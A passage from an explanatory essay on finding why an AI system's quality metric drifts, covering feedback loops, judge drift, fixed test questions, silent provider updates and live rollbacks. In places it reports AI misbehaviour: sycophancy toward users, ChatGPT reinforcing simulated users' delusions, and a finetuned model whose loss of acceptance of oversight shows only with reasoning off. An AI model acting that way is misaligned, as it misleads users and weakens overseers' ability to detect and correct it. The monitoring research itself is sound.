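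More recent data suggest that rated conversations can also help reduce the problem. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations that sought personal guidance in March and April 2026, and in 25% of those about relationships. These figures come from a different judge and measure a different behaviour, so they don't continue the earlier trend. Anthropic studied how Claude gave in to users' pushback, then trained new models on artificial conversations with the same patterns. It tested the new models on real conversations from user feedback in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training had changed too, so Anthropic couldn't say how much of the improvement came from the new data.

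## How feedback loops show up in a metric

Sharma and colleagues found little sign of a training loop in the one preference model they tested, but a system's outputs can return to it by other routes. The route affects whether a metric moves in steps or smoothly, whether it stops moving, and whether a worse value means worse performance.

### Four routes back to the system

| Loop | How the outputs return |
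|---|---|
| Training on generated data | People publish a model's text or images, and developers collect them to train the next model |
| Labels only where the model acted | The model selects which cases people check, and only those cases supply labels for the next round of training |
| Users who adapt | People learn what the model rewards and change what they submit |
| Prevented outcomes | A correct warning leads to action, the predicted event doesn't happen, and the records count the warning as wrong |

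One system can contain several of these loops. A lender sees repayments only from the applicants it accepted, and future applicants may rearrange their finances to get a better score. But retraining alone doesn't make a loop. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) points out that a model's decisions don't select the data if every new example enters the training data with its label, whatever the model decided. A weather service can retrain its rain forecast every day without a loop, because the forecast doesn't change the rain or the record of it.

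### The loop gain

Let x(t) be the excess in cycle t, meaning how far the flagged rate is above its healthy level. A cycle could be one retraining or one week of users' reactions. The loop gain g is how much of the excess carries over to the next cycle, and b is the outside push, the new excess that each cycle adds for some other reason. Then

x(t + 1) = g·x(t) + b.

With a push of 0.1 percentage points and no excess at the start, three values of g give:

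| Cycle | g = 0.5 | g = 0.9 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.59 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 5.73 |
| Plateau | 0.20 | 1.00 | None |

When the gain g is below 1, the excess x stops growing once the amount that fades in each cycle, (1 − g)x, equals the push b. The excess therefore levels off at b/(1 − g), which is twice the push for a gain of 0.5 and ten times the push for a gain of 0.9. When g is above 1, each cycle adds more than the one before.

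Suppose the excess is 1 point when the company removes the outside push, so b becomes zero. After ten cycles, the excess is almost zero if g is 0.5, 0.35 points if g is 0.9, and 2.59 points if g is 1.1. An engineer who correctly fixes the original fault could therefore see a slow recovery and wrongly decide that the fix had failed, or see the metric keep rising.

Six months of data may not reveal which kind of loop is present. If the company retrains its assistant monthly, the observed rise of 0.82 points in six cycles could come from a push of 0.1 points and a gain of 1.124, or from a push of 0.2 points and a gain of 0.845. In the third month, the excess is 0.34 points in the first case and 0.51 in the second, compared with 0.41 on a straight line. The standard error of a monthly figure is about 0.06 points, so both curves are hard to tell from the line. By the end of a year, the excess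 would be 2.5 points in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

### Staircases, smooth curves and ordinary adoption

A feedback loop that works through retraining moves the metric in steps. The excess stays the same between releases because the model does, then jumps when the next version goes out. If the push is constant, each step is g times the size of the last. With a gain of 0.9, the steps are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081 points, so you can calculate the gain from their ratio without knowing the push. To measure each step with a standard error of 0.01 points, the company would have to judge about 3.6 million conversations a month. Some operators also limit how much a model can change at each retraining, which would make the steps even smaller. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) includes this technique in its review of ways to stabilise such loops.

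User adaptation usually produces a smoother curve. Some people notice what a system rewards sooner than others, and they change their habits gradually, so the average moves a little every day, even between releases.

Saturation changes the shape of both curves. A flagged rate can't exceed 100%, and as more conversations become affected, fewer remain for the loop to change. The gain falls, the steps get smaller, and growth that first looked exponential becomes S-shaped.

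Ordinary adoption can produce the same S-shape. Suppose people who use the assistant for a new, difficult task tell their friends about it, and each recruits an average of 0.1 new users a week while most people haven't heard of it. The share of people who have adopted the task, a, then grows by 0.1·a(1 − a) a week. The flagged rate rises with it, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Adoption reinforces itself as users tell others, but the assistant's answers need not influence it.

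A levelling-off curve can also occur without feedback. In the earlier example of a faulty update that 15% of the remaining users install each week, the excess after w weeks is 0.82 × (1 − 0.85ʷ), which satisfies the recurrence exactly with g = 0.85 and b = 0.123. A program that fitted the recurrence to this series would report a loop gain of 0.85 even though there is no feedback.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

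In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper examines what happens when an operator keeps retraining a model on the resulting data.

Their simplest example has the same form as the recurrence. An input X is either +1 or −1, and the chance that the outcome is 1 is

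½ + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the effect X would have without the model, θ is the effect the current model predicts, and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. A model retrained on this data learns both parts, so θ(t + 1) = μ + ε·θ(t). The gain is ε, the push is μ, and with repeated retraining θ settles at μ/(1 − ε). At that point the model is performatively stable, meaning it is the best fit to the data it helps to produce. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, θ settles at 0.125, a quarter above the effect X would have had without the model. A chart of the model's error would then be flat, even though the loop would still be operating.

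For more complicated models, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. Here ε limits how far the data moves when the model's parameters change, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss (the error that training minimises) can change, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model; otherwise, it may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½, and 1 otherwise, so with each retraining the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. This corresponds to a negative gain, where each cycle overcorrects the last.

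Perdomo and colleagues tested the theory on 18,357 real credit records with simulated applicants. The applicants could adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining converged in a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly. In each round, the researchers measured the loss after retraining and again after applicants had reacted. Retraining lowers the loss on current data, and the reaction can raise it again, so this kind of loop can also produce a sawtooth in the loss. The applicants followed a formula, so the experiment shows how such a loop would behave but not how strongly real borrowers react.

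When the theorem's conditions don't hold, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that an operator can still reach stability with a mixture of models, even when predictions influence both inputs and outcomes in arbitrary ways.

### Police patrols that select their own data

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends police to the areas where it expects the most crime. Officers record crimes only where they patrol, and the software trains on those records to make its next prediction.

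One model of predictive policing is an urn with balls of two colours, one for each area an officer might patrol. Every day, a ball drawn at random decides where the officer goes. The ball returns to the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in too. When both areas have the same crime rate, chance determines the long-run share of patrols each area gets. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. When the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the share of patrols in the second area eventually approaches 100%.

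A runaway loop can take a very long time to show up in a metric. If each area starts with 100 records, a rough calculation suggests the second area would need about three trillion records before its share reached 90%, so this loop would look flat on any real chart.

The effect is faster when crime rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, starting the urn with one ball for each past incident, 609 for the first area and 379 for the second. They estimated that the areas had 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Patrols in proportion to crime would have put 56.7% of officers in the first area, but over 1,000 simulated days that area's share moved towards 100%. Incidents that residents report weaken the loop, because they don't depend on patrols. If reported and discovered incidents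 have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives the first area a share of about 60%, which is much closer to 56.7% but still too high.

Researchers simulated a year of predictions 300 times using the model from PredPol, then a commercial product. The predictions varied widely between runs and didn't converge to each area's true share of crime. The researchers corrected this by discarding records in proportion to patrols. If 90% of patrols go to one of two areas, the system drops 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. With this filter, the predictions fluctuated around the correct share. The filter relies on officers finding crimes at the true rate wherever they go, which is unlikely in practice.

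### Clinical warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a hospital model raises an alert for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 50 of those 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Another 10 patients deteriorate without an alert. The model's precision, the share of alerts that are right, is 50%, and its sensitivity is 50 out of 60, or 83%. Doctors then act on the alerts and prevent 30 of the 50 cases. Only 20 alerts now look right, so precision falls to 20% and sensitivity to 20 out of 30, or 67%. If doctors came to trust the alerts over several months, both figures would decline gradually, as they would if the model were failing.

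Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026). When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low in relative terms and precision about 65% too low, although the model had not changed. They corrected the figures by estimating how many bad outcomes the extra treatment had prevented. The correction worked well in simulations, but it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get from ordinary records because doctors tend to treat sicker patients.

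A simpler check is to look at the patients without an alert. In the example, 10 of these 900 patients deteriorate, and that number stays the same after doctors start to act on the alerts. It would rise if the model were missing more patients than before. Ansari and colleagues show that this part of the evaluation stays unbiased as long as the model affects treatment only through its alerts.

Retraining on the altered outcomes can then damage the model. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation that used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly identified, after one retraining. In another scenario, a new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when researchers created it after a kidney-injury model had been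 in use. A feedback loop can therefore pass from one model to another, and its effects may not coincide with the affected model's own releases.

The opposite loop can make a harmful model look accurate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical rule that doctors withhold a blood-oxygenating machine from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model gives a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, doctors withhold the machine, and the patient dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses when this can happen and finds that if a model becomes worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, that may even be a sign that using it has helped.

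### Models trained on generated data

When developers train each model on the outputs of the last, errors can accumulate and rare content can vanish, a process known as model collapse. Suppose a phrase appears once in every 1,000 examples, and each generation trains on 1,000 examples from the previous one. The next training set has a 37% chance of not containing the phrase. A model that only reproduces its training data can never bring the phrase back. If 100 of the 1,000 examples are new human ones, the phrase has about a 10% chance of returning in each generation.

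*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes the best-known experiments, from 2024, in which Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect with simple statistical models and OPT, a language model that is now long out of date. The models drifted away from the true distribution and permanently lost rare events.

Recent papers examine how much human data is enough to prevent model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) considers collapse inevitable when all the training data is synthetic and warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that enough human data prevents collapse, but that small, fixed proportions don't. No single percentage is safe for every model, because the result also depends on how developers select and combine the data. *ForTIFAI* (2025) instead changed the training objective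 so that the model ignored tokens it already predicted with high confidence. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they began to collapse, so the method delays collapse but doesn't prevent it.

According to earlier research summarised in *SynthSentry* (2026), collapse cuts off the rare end of the distribution rather than shrinking all of it equally. An assistant could therefore get much worse in uncommon languages or specialist subjects while the overall flagged rate barely moved.

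The loop can also run through users' beliefs. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modelled users who learn from an assistant while the assistant learns from them. Each side treats the other's opinion as independent evidence, so both count the same evidence repeatedly. The gain around the loop is the number of users, times the weight the assistant gives each user's belief, times the weight each user gives the assistant's. They ran 15 simulations at each of three gains. The group's belief converged to the truth at a gain of 0.9 and settled on a false value every time at 1.1. With 100 users, the gain exceeds 1 if both weights are above 0.1. Real users can check facts elsewhere and may trust an assistant less when it reflects the views of more people, and both would lower the gain.

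### Separating a loop from an outside cause

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists an unsolved problem in medicine, which is how to distinguish a shift in the data from the effects of a model's own interventions. A metric's curve isn't enough to distinguish them, but it can help to check whether changes follow the system's cycles, whether they depend on exposure to its outputs, and what happens when the operator breaks the feedback loop.

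Qiu and colleagues looked for the first kind in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after new versions came out, and stayed lower. This fits a loop in which each version learns from users and then influences them. But variety rose in some cases, and a release can also change what people use an assistant for. A drop on a release date is therefore good evidence that the release mattered, but weak evidence that the new model had learned from earlier users. Changing the retraining schedule would be a stronger test. If the company switched from retraining every month to every two months, steps caused by a training loop should move to the new dates, while an outside trend should continue as before.

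If the loop works through users' reactions, the people who see more of the system's outputs should change more. Heavy users differ from light users in other ways, so the best comparison varies the outputs deliberately. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, designed a test called CheckerBoard that does this for classifiers:

1. Divide the inputs into groups by the value of one feature, such as income.
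2. Give every input in one group the prediction "yes" and every input in the next group "no", whatever the right answer is.
3. Swap the predictions after a fixed number of inputs, and keep swapping.
4. Check whether the number of similar inputs grows or shrinks depending on the prediction.

If approved loans attract more applications from similar people, for example, applications should rise in whichever group is currently getting approvals. An outside trend would be unlikely to change direction every time approvals switch between groups.

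In simulations where one class had a feedback loop, CheckerBoard detected it in 72% of runs when the loop was weak and in 94% to 96% when it was stronger. It also handled most outside drift well, but gave false detections in up to 20% of runs without a loop, far more than the 1% expected from its significance level. It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, so it may also struggle with other metrics based on rare events. It also worked poorly once a loop had saturated, because the inputs had stopped changing. All the loops were simulated, and a real test would require making deliberately wrong predictions, which a hospital, for instance, could not accept.

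Ordinary drift detectors aren't enough to identify feedback loops. Gower-Winter and colleagues tried two, ADWIN and DDM. ADWIN often detected changes in the inputs but couldn't show whether the model had caused them. DDM, which monitors for rising errors, missed every loop because the loops in the experiment didn't make the model less accurate.

Comparing users by exposure is harder when the feedback loop runs through training. If ratings from some users make the next version more flattering, everyone who uses that version gets the flattery, including people who never rated anything. A holdout group using the same model would then show no difference, so the company would have to compare models trained with and without the ratings.

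Cutting the loop gives the most direct evidence, but the result depends on where the cut is. For example, a training loop might have a gain of 0.9, a push of 0.1 points and an excess that has reached 1 point. If the company stops retraining, the excess stays at 1 point because the current model doesn't change. If it trains a replacement on data that earlier versions haven't influenced, the excess should fall to about 0.1 points, the amount the push adds in one cycle. An excess that came entirely from harder questions would remain. Where users have adapted, the excess may fade slowly even after a complete cut, because their habits take time to change.

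The replacement model must differ from the original only in the training data that came from the feedback loop. Otherwise, an improvement could come from removing a corrupted file or from training for less time. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tests whether repeated training on generated biographies increases social bias. It includes a suitable control, a model trained repeatedly on the human-written data alone, which separates the effect of the generated text from the effect of repeated training.

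## Re-running old and new data to isolate the part that changed

A control that differs in only one respect is useful for more than feedback loops. The company's flagged rate depends on the model that answers, the traffic it receives and the judge that scores the answers, and all three may have changed during the half-year. If the company has kept the old version of each, it can run every combination of old and new versions and see which changes raise the rate.

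### Eight combinations of model, traffic and judge

Two versions of three parts make 2³ = 8 combinations. The company takes 10,000 conversations from the first weeks and 10,000 from the last, has both models answer both sets, and has both judges score all four sets of answers. Suppose it gets these flagged rates:

| Model | Traffic | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 1.40% | 1.54% |
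| New | Old | 1.50% | 1.65% |
| Old | New | 1.60% | 1.76% |
| New | New | 2.02% | 2.22% |

The all-old and all-new results should match what the live system recorded, apart from random variation. If the old parts together gave 0.9% instead of 1.4%, something outside the re-run, such as the servers or a search tool, must also be affecting the results, and the company should find it before relying on the other figures.

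The new model alone raises the 1.40% rate by 0.10 percentage points, the new traffic alone by 0.20 and the new judge alone by 0.14. The new judge flags about 10% more than the old one in every row.

The difference between the two judges is also easy to measure, because both score the same answers. Say that among the first 10,000 answers, the new judge flags 20 that the old judge passed and passes 6 that the old judge flagged. Only these 26 disagreements add uncertainty, so the difference of 14 flags has a standard error of √26, or about 5. If each judge had scored a separate sample of answers, the standard error would be about 17, and a difference of 14 would be indistinguishable from noise. Comparing the two models is noisier, because each writes new answers and may answer the same question differently each time.

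### When two parts interact

The three separate effects add up to 0.44 points, but the rate rose by 0.82. Most of the remaining 0.38 comes from an interaction between the new model and the new traffic. With the old judge, the two together raise the rate by 0.62 points, 0.32 more than the sum of their separate effects. The new model might, for instance, lose track of long conversations, which have become more common. A company that only changed one part at a time would miss this interaction and might look for a fourth cause.

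Working backwards from the present gives different answers. Restoring only the old model lowers the rate by 0.46 points, only the old traffic by 0.57, and only the old judge by 0.20. These add up to 1.23 points, far more than the whole rise, because the interaction between the model and the traffic is counted twice, once for each.

The new model's effect on the old traffic is 0.10 points, but the company would gain 0.46 points by withdrawing it now, so 0.46 is the right figure for a decision about a rollback. If the company needs shares that add up to 0.82, the Shapley method gives 0.275 points to the model, 0.380 to the traffic and 0.165 to the judge. But those averages don't show the most useful finding, which is that the new model does badly on the new questions.

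Interactions also take more data to establish. This one is calculated from four rates, so with 10,000 conversations per combination its standard error is about 0.25 points, nearly as large as the interaction itself. The company would need about 56,000 conversations per combination for the interaction to be three standard errors from zero, or somewhat fewer if the two models tend to fail on the same questions.

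### Checking the judge

The judge is the easiest part to check, because the company already has the model's answers. It can score this week's answers with a frozen copy of the old judge, or score stored answers from week 1 with the new judge.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* sorts judge changes into three kinds. If the new version scores everything higher or lower but keeps the same order, the operator can convert old scores into new ones. If it ranks items differently, no conversion works and the new version has to rescore the old items. If it gives nearly everything the same score, as the new Mistral-Small did, the operator shouldn't use it for that task. Reading that judge's comments wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal before giving the usual score. About 200 calls on well-chosen items were enough to tell the three kinds apart.

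Those items should resemble the real traffic. The new Mistral-Small failed on research proposals but still distinguished good from bad in code reviews. A newer version of Gemma was clearly stricter than its predecessor on specially constructed items, but the difference was much smaller on ordinary ones and could have been due to chance.

If the company hasn't kept the old judge, it needs a set of stored answers with human labels. Li proposes mixing these "anchors" into the items the judge routinely scores. The answers and their labels never change, so any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. In an experiment, Li replaced one Gemini judge with a more lenient version. With 200 anchors and one anchor call for every five items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistants' answers and 50 of 60 on summaries.

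The anchors also have to reveal a change in the judge faster than the monitor they protect reacts to it. With only 50 anchors and one call for every 20 items, Li's method attributed 48 of 60 simulated changes in the judge to the product, and a company that trusted it would have withdrawn a healthy product. When the method attributes a change to the judge, the product may also have worsened. Li made both worse at once, and the version with more anchor data attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on assistants' answers. It is designed to do this because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. The company then has to rescore the recent answers with a judge it trusts.

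Old anchors can also miss a problem that appears only in a new model's answers, as in Fiedler's biology test, so the company needs fresh human labels for each release. But people's standards can change too. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They used only models that hadn't changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. It also rose among people who kept voting, so changes in who voted can't explain the whole increase.

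On a dashboard, 17 of the 18 most frequently judged models would have seemed to be getting steadily worse. The metric rose slowly in almost every category, probably because of a change in the measurement rather than the models, although voters may also have written harder prompts in ways that the researchers' controls missed. Since nearly all the models shared the rise, the researchers could estimate its size for each model from the others and subtract it. That cut the average model's trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company can check for a similar change by mixing some old answers into each new batch for its human reviewers. If the reviewers have become stricter, they will mark down the old answers as well.

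Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest runs these checks day to day. Before a metric goes live, the language-model judge must pass a test on examples that policy experts have labeled. Afterwards, people check a random sample of each day's labels, and the company repeats the expert test with new examples. Pinterest also stores the model, prompt and policy versions behind every label, so an analyst can see whether a jump in the metric coincided with a change in the judge.

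The sampling can change too. Pinterest uses a separate model's risk scores to sample likely violations more often, then gives each of them less weight in the estimate. When it updates the scoring model, it draws samples with both the old and new scores and checks that the estimates agree within their margins of error. A worse scoring model should make the estimate less precise but leave its average unchanged.

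Dobi and colleagues give the usual formula for correcting a rate for the judge's errors and specify that the error rates must come from the same period as the data. In the invented example, suppose the old judge flags 80% of bad answers and 0.2% of good ones, and the new judge flags 88% and 0.22%. The corrected rate then rises from 1.50% to 2.28%. An analyst who applied the old judge's error rates to the final raw rate of 2.22% would get 2.53% and overstate the real rise by about a third.

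The correction also adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a formula that includes the sampling error in the human-labeled set. With labels for 1,000 good answers and 200 bad ones, the standard error of the final rate is 0.24 points, compared with 0.17 if the company knew the judge's error rates exactly. When failures are this rare, false alarms on good answers matter more than missed bad ones, so the best split for a fixed number of labels is about six good answers for every bad one. Pinterest leaves its main metric uncorrected for simplicity and tracks the judge's error rates separately.

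### Fixed questions for a model on someone else's servers

Many companies rent their model through an API and can't store a copy of it, but they can store a set of questions. If a company sends the same questions with the same settings every week, and the same judge scores the replies, a change in the scores larger than the noise must come from the provider's side.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggest grouping the questions by what could go wrong, such as insecure code or badly formatted output, and setting a pass mark for each group. The company would adopt only updates that passed in every group. In a small trial with 25 prompts, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues suspected an unannounced change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times. Code that fails one run in five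 will still pass four runs in a row 41% of the time, so the failure could easily have happened by chance.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) report a much larger change in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, their study of how ChatGPT responds to simulated users with delusions or conspiracy theories. They compared their early October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5, accessed through the API, with an earlier benchmark's mid-August results on the same 14 opening prompts. In August, negative behaviour such as reinforcing delusions was about ten times as common as positive behaviour such as pushing back. In October the ratio was roughly reversed, although the API name was the same.

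GPT-5 judged both sets of conversations, and ChatGPT-4o's results stayed roughly level, so a stricter or more lenient judge is an unlikely explanation. The sample was small and the two research teams ran the tests separately, but neither seems enough to explain a complete reversal. With only two dates, we can't tell whether the model changed in one step or several. A company could narrow that down by running the questions weekly.

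The API may also differ from the product people use. In October, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. This is another reason to send test questions by the same route as users' questions.

### Measuring how small a change the questions can detect

A flat result on fixed questions means little unless the company knows how large a change could have gone undetected. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats this as a calibration problem. A model's disposition is its stable tendency to behave in a certain way, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. Kaplan tested three dispositions. For one of them, self-interest, Kaplan used 30 questions, each worded six ways, to check whether the model turns down access or resources that its task doesn't need.

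Kaplan first ran a null test, in which each model answered every question twice, so the true difference was zero. Across 40 model set-ups, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest, but the signed differences averaged only 0.6 points. Two of the 40 confidence intervals excluded zero, the number expected by chance at the 5% level. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness and little from the judge, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better judge.

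The smallest change that such a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. This was about 3 to 11 points for self-interest and acceptance of oversight, and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests, which had only 35 questions. By the same rule, the company would need about 4,100 independent replies each from before and after to reliably detect a rise in its own rate from 1.4% to 2.22%. It would need far fewer if it picked questions that the assistant already fails fairly often.

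To check that the instrument responds to real changes, Kaplan trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, part of it subtly harmful. The table gives the change in the share of acceptable answers about self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice:

| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
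| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice looked normal with reasoning on but was 30 points worse with reasoning off. An operator who tested it with reasoning on and later turned reasoning off to save money would see the metric suddenly worsen, search that week's changes, and miss the damage that training had done long before. The operator should therefore test both settings and record the reasoning setting with every result.

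An overall score can also hide such a change. In a preliminary run, the model trained entirely on harmful advice showed no clear decline in a score averaged over seven dispositions, although its self-interest score was about 18 points worse.

The judge's biases only partly cancel when the same judge scores the model before and after a change, although Kaplan argues that they cancel. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the false positives cancel, but missed failures still shrink the difference. A judge that catches 80% of bad answers and flags 0.2% of good ones will turn a true rise of 1 point in the failure rate into about 0.8. The error rates may also change if the model starts to write differently, as Fiedler found. Kaplan didn't test closed models or updates by providers. The same model gave results up to about 3 points apart on different servers, so a small shift in scores from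 a provider's API could come from the hardware.

### Updates that providers don't disclose

When the fixed questions do show a change, customers will often struggle to connect it to a particular update. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall's *Silent Updates* examined what nine model developers and seven hosting companies disclose. All nine developers offered dated or versioned model names, but only two published a list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months. Answers can also change without a new model, for example through edits to hidden instructions or safety filters.

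Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering an API call was the one that produced those results. The hosting company Replicate comes closest to solving this by giving each deployed version an identifier computed from its contents, so a customer can check that today's version is identical to the one they tested.

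These figures measure disclosure, so they can't show how often providers change models silently. One person assigned the scores, and the second author checked them against the evidence. A company should choose a dated model version where it can, log the version name that comes with every reply, and keep running the fixed questions anyway. It should read the contract first, since six of the nine developers had terms that forbid or might discourage benchmarking.

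### Interventions on the live system

Re-runs happen outside the product. To find out what a change does to real users, the company has to intervene in the live system.

The simplest intervention is to roll back to the previous version. If the flagged rate falls, the release probably contributed, but if everyone is rolled back at once, the end of a news event or a busy season could also explain the fall. Rolling back for a random half of users avoids this problem. If the halves then have the same rate, the release isn't keeping the rate high, unless people have kept habits they learned from it. In the invented table, a rollback would lower the rate by 0.46 points and leave 0.36 points of the rise unexplained.

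An ablation removes one component at a time, as Anthropic did with the lines of Claude Code's prompt. It can show that a component isn't the sole cause of a problem. But if two lines both tell the assistant to be brief, removing either may change nothing, and an engineer could wrongly rule out both. The solution is to also remove suspected components together.

Ablating training data means retraining the model without the suspect part, and the comparison has to be fair. In Kaplan's experiments, training Qwen on correct medical advice alone lowered its refusals of harmful requests by 31 points with reasoning off. Kaplan compared the model trained on harmful advice with one that had the same amount of training on correct answers to the same questions. Using the original model for comparison would have meant attributing that 31-point drop to the harmful advice as well.

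The company can give a new release to a random group of users first and compare them with everyone else. It should assign each user to one version and sample the two groups separately. If only 10% of users have the release, an ordinary sample of 10,000 conversations includes about 1,000 of theirs. With that few, even a rise from 1.4% to 2.22% would be less than two standard errors.

Such comparisons usually last days or weeks. To catch a slow effect, or many small ones that add up, the company can keep a random holdout group of users who never get the changes. If the holdout's flagged rate climbs as fast as everyone else's, the new releases can't be the main cause. The remaining candidates are external drift, a changed judge or a fault that was already in the old version. If the holdout's rate stays flat, the cause is something its users didn't receive. The holdout must keep the old model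 as well as the old settings, or the comparison will miss a feedback loop that runs through training.

| Test | Result | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge rescores old and new answers | The whole rise remains | A change in the judge |
| Rollback for a random half of users | No difference between the halves | An effect of the release that ends when it is withdrawn |
| Removing one component | No change | That component as the sole cause |
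| Release to random users | No difference between the groups | A quick effect of the release |
| Holdout on the old version | The holdout stays flat | External drift or a changed judge as the whole cause |

As in the test for a uniform rise, "no difference" should mean that the confidence interval excludes any difference large enough to matter.

### When the company can't repeat the past

All these methods need things that companies often don't keep. When a provider retires the old model, the company can't run half of the eight combinations. Sometimes another host still offers the model. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September. But another host may add its own filters or run the model at a lower numerical precision, so the company should first check that the hosted version reproduces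 some of the old results.

The old conversations may also be gone, deleted to save storage costs or to comply with privacy rules. Even if the logs exist, users may not have agreed to have their conversations sent to a new model. Conversations from users who consent are a partial substitute, but those users may differ from the rest. The company can at least keep the fixed questions and every reply to them, since they contain no user data and a better judge can rescore the replies later.

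A fixed set of questions will also miss rare faults. If a bug affects one conversation in 1,000, a test set of 500 has a 61% chance of never triggering it. Adding questions won't help if the set leaves out the conditions that trigger the fault, such as the hour-long break that set off the bug in Claude Code.

The hardest limit on re-running stored traffic is that it depends on the old model. In a stored conversation, the user's second message responds to what the old model wrote. If the new model answers the first message differently, the second may make no sense. The company can re-run only first messages, but it can't detect faults that build up over a conversation that way. It can also give the new model the old conversation up to the last message, which makes the new model continue from the old model's mistakes.

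Users also adapt their questions to the assistant over time. In the re-run, this would appear as an effect of traffic, even if the model had caused it. Similarly, a feedback loop that runs through training would appear as an effect of the new model. A crossed re-run can therefore show whether a feedback loop's effect is in the traffic or the model, but not whether the loop exists.

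## How OpenAI traced the goblin habit in its models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models gradually began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures more often in their metaphors. OpenAI tracked the rise by counting words, traced it to the models' training, and argues that a feedback loop helped it spread.

### From a verbal tic to a personality setting

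In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. A word that was rare is still rare after a 175% rise, which multiplies its rate by 2.75. If one response in 10,000 mentioned goblins before the launch, a company sampling 10,000 responses a week would have seen about one mention a week before it and about three after. But counting a word takes little compute, so a company can do it on millions of responses, where the same rise would be obvious.

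The habit was older than GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the blogger's chats contain "gremlin" from November 2024, when the model was GPT-4o, and "goblin" from March 2025. These are one person's chats, so they can't show how common the words were.

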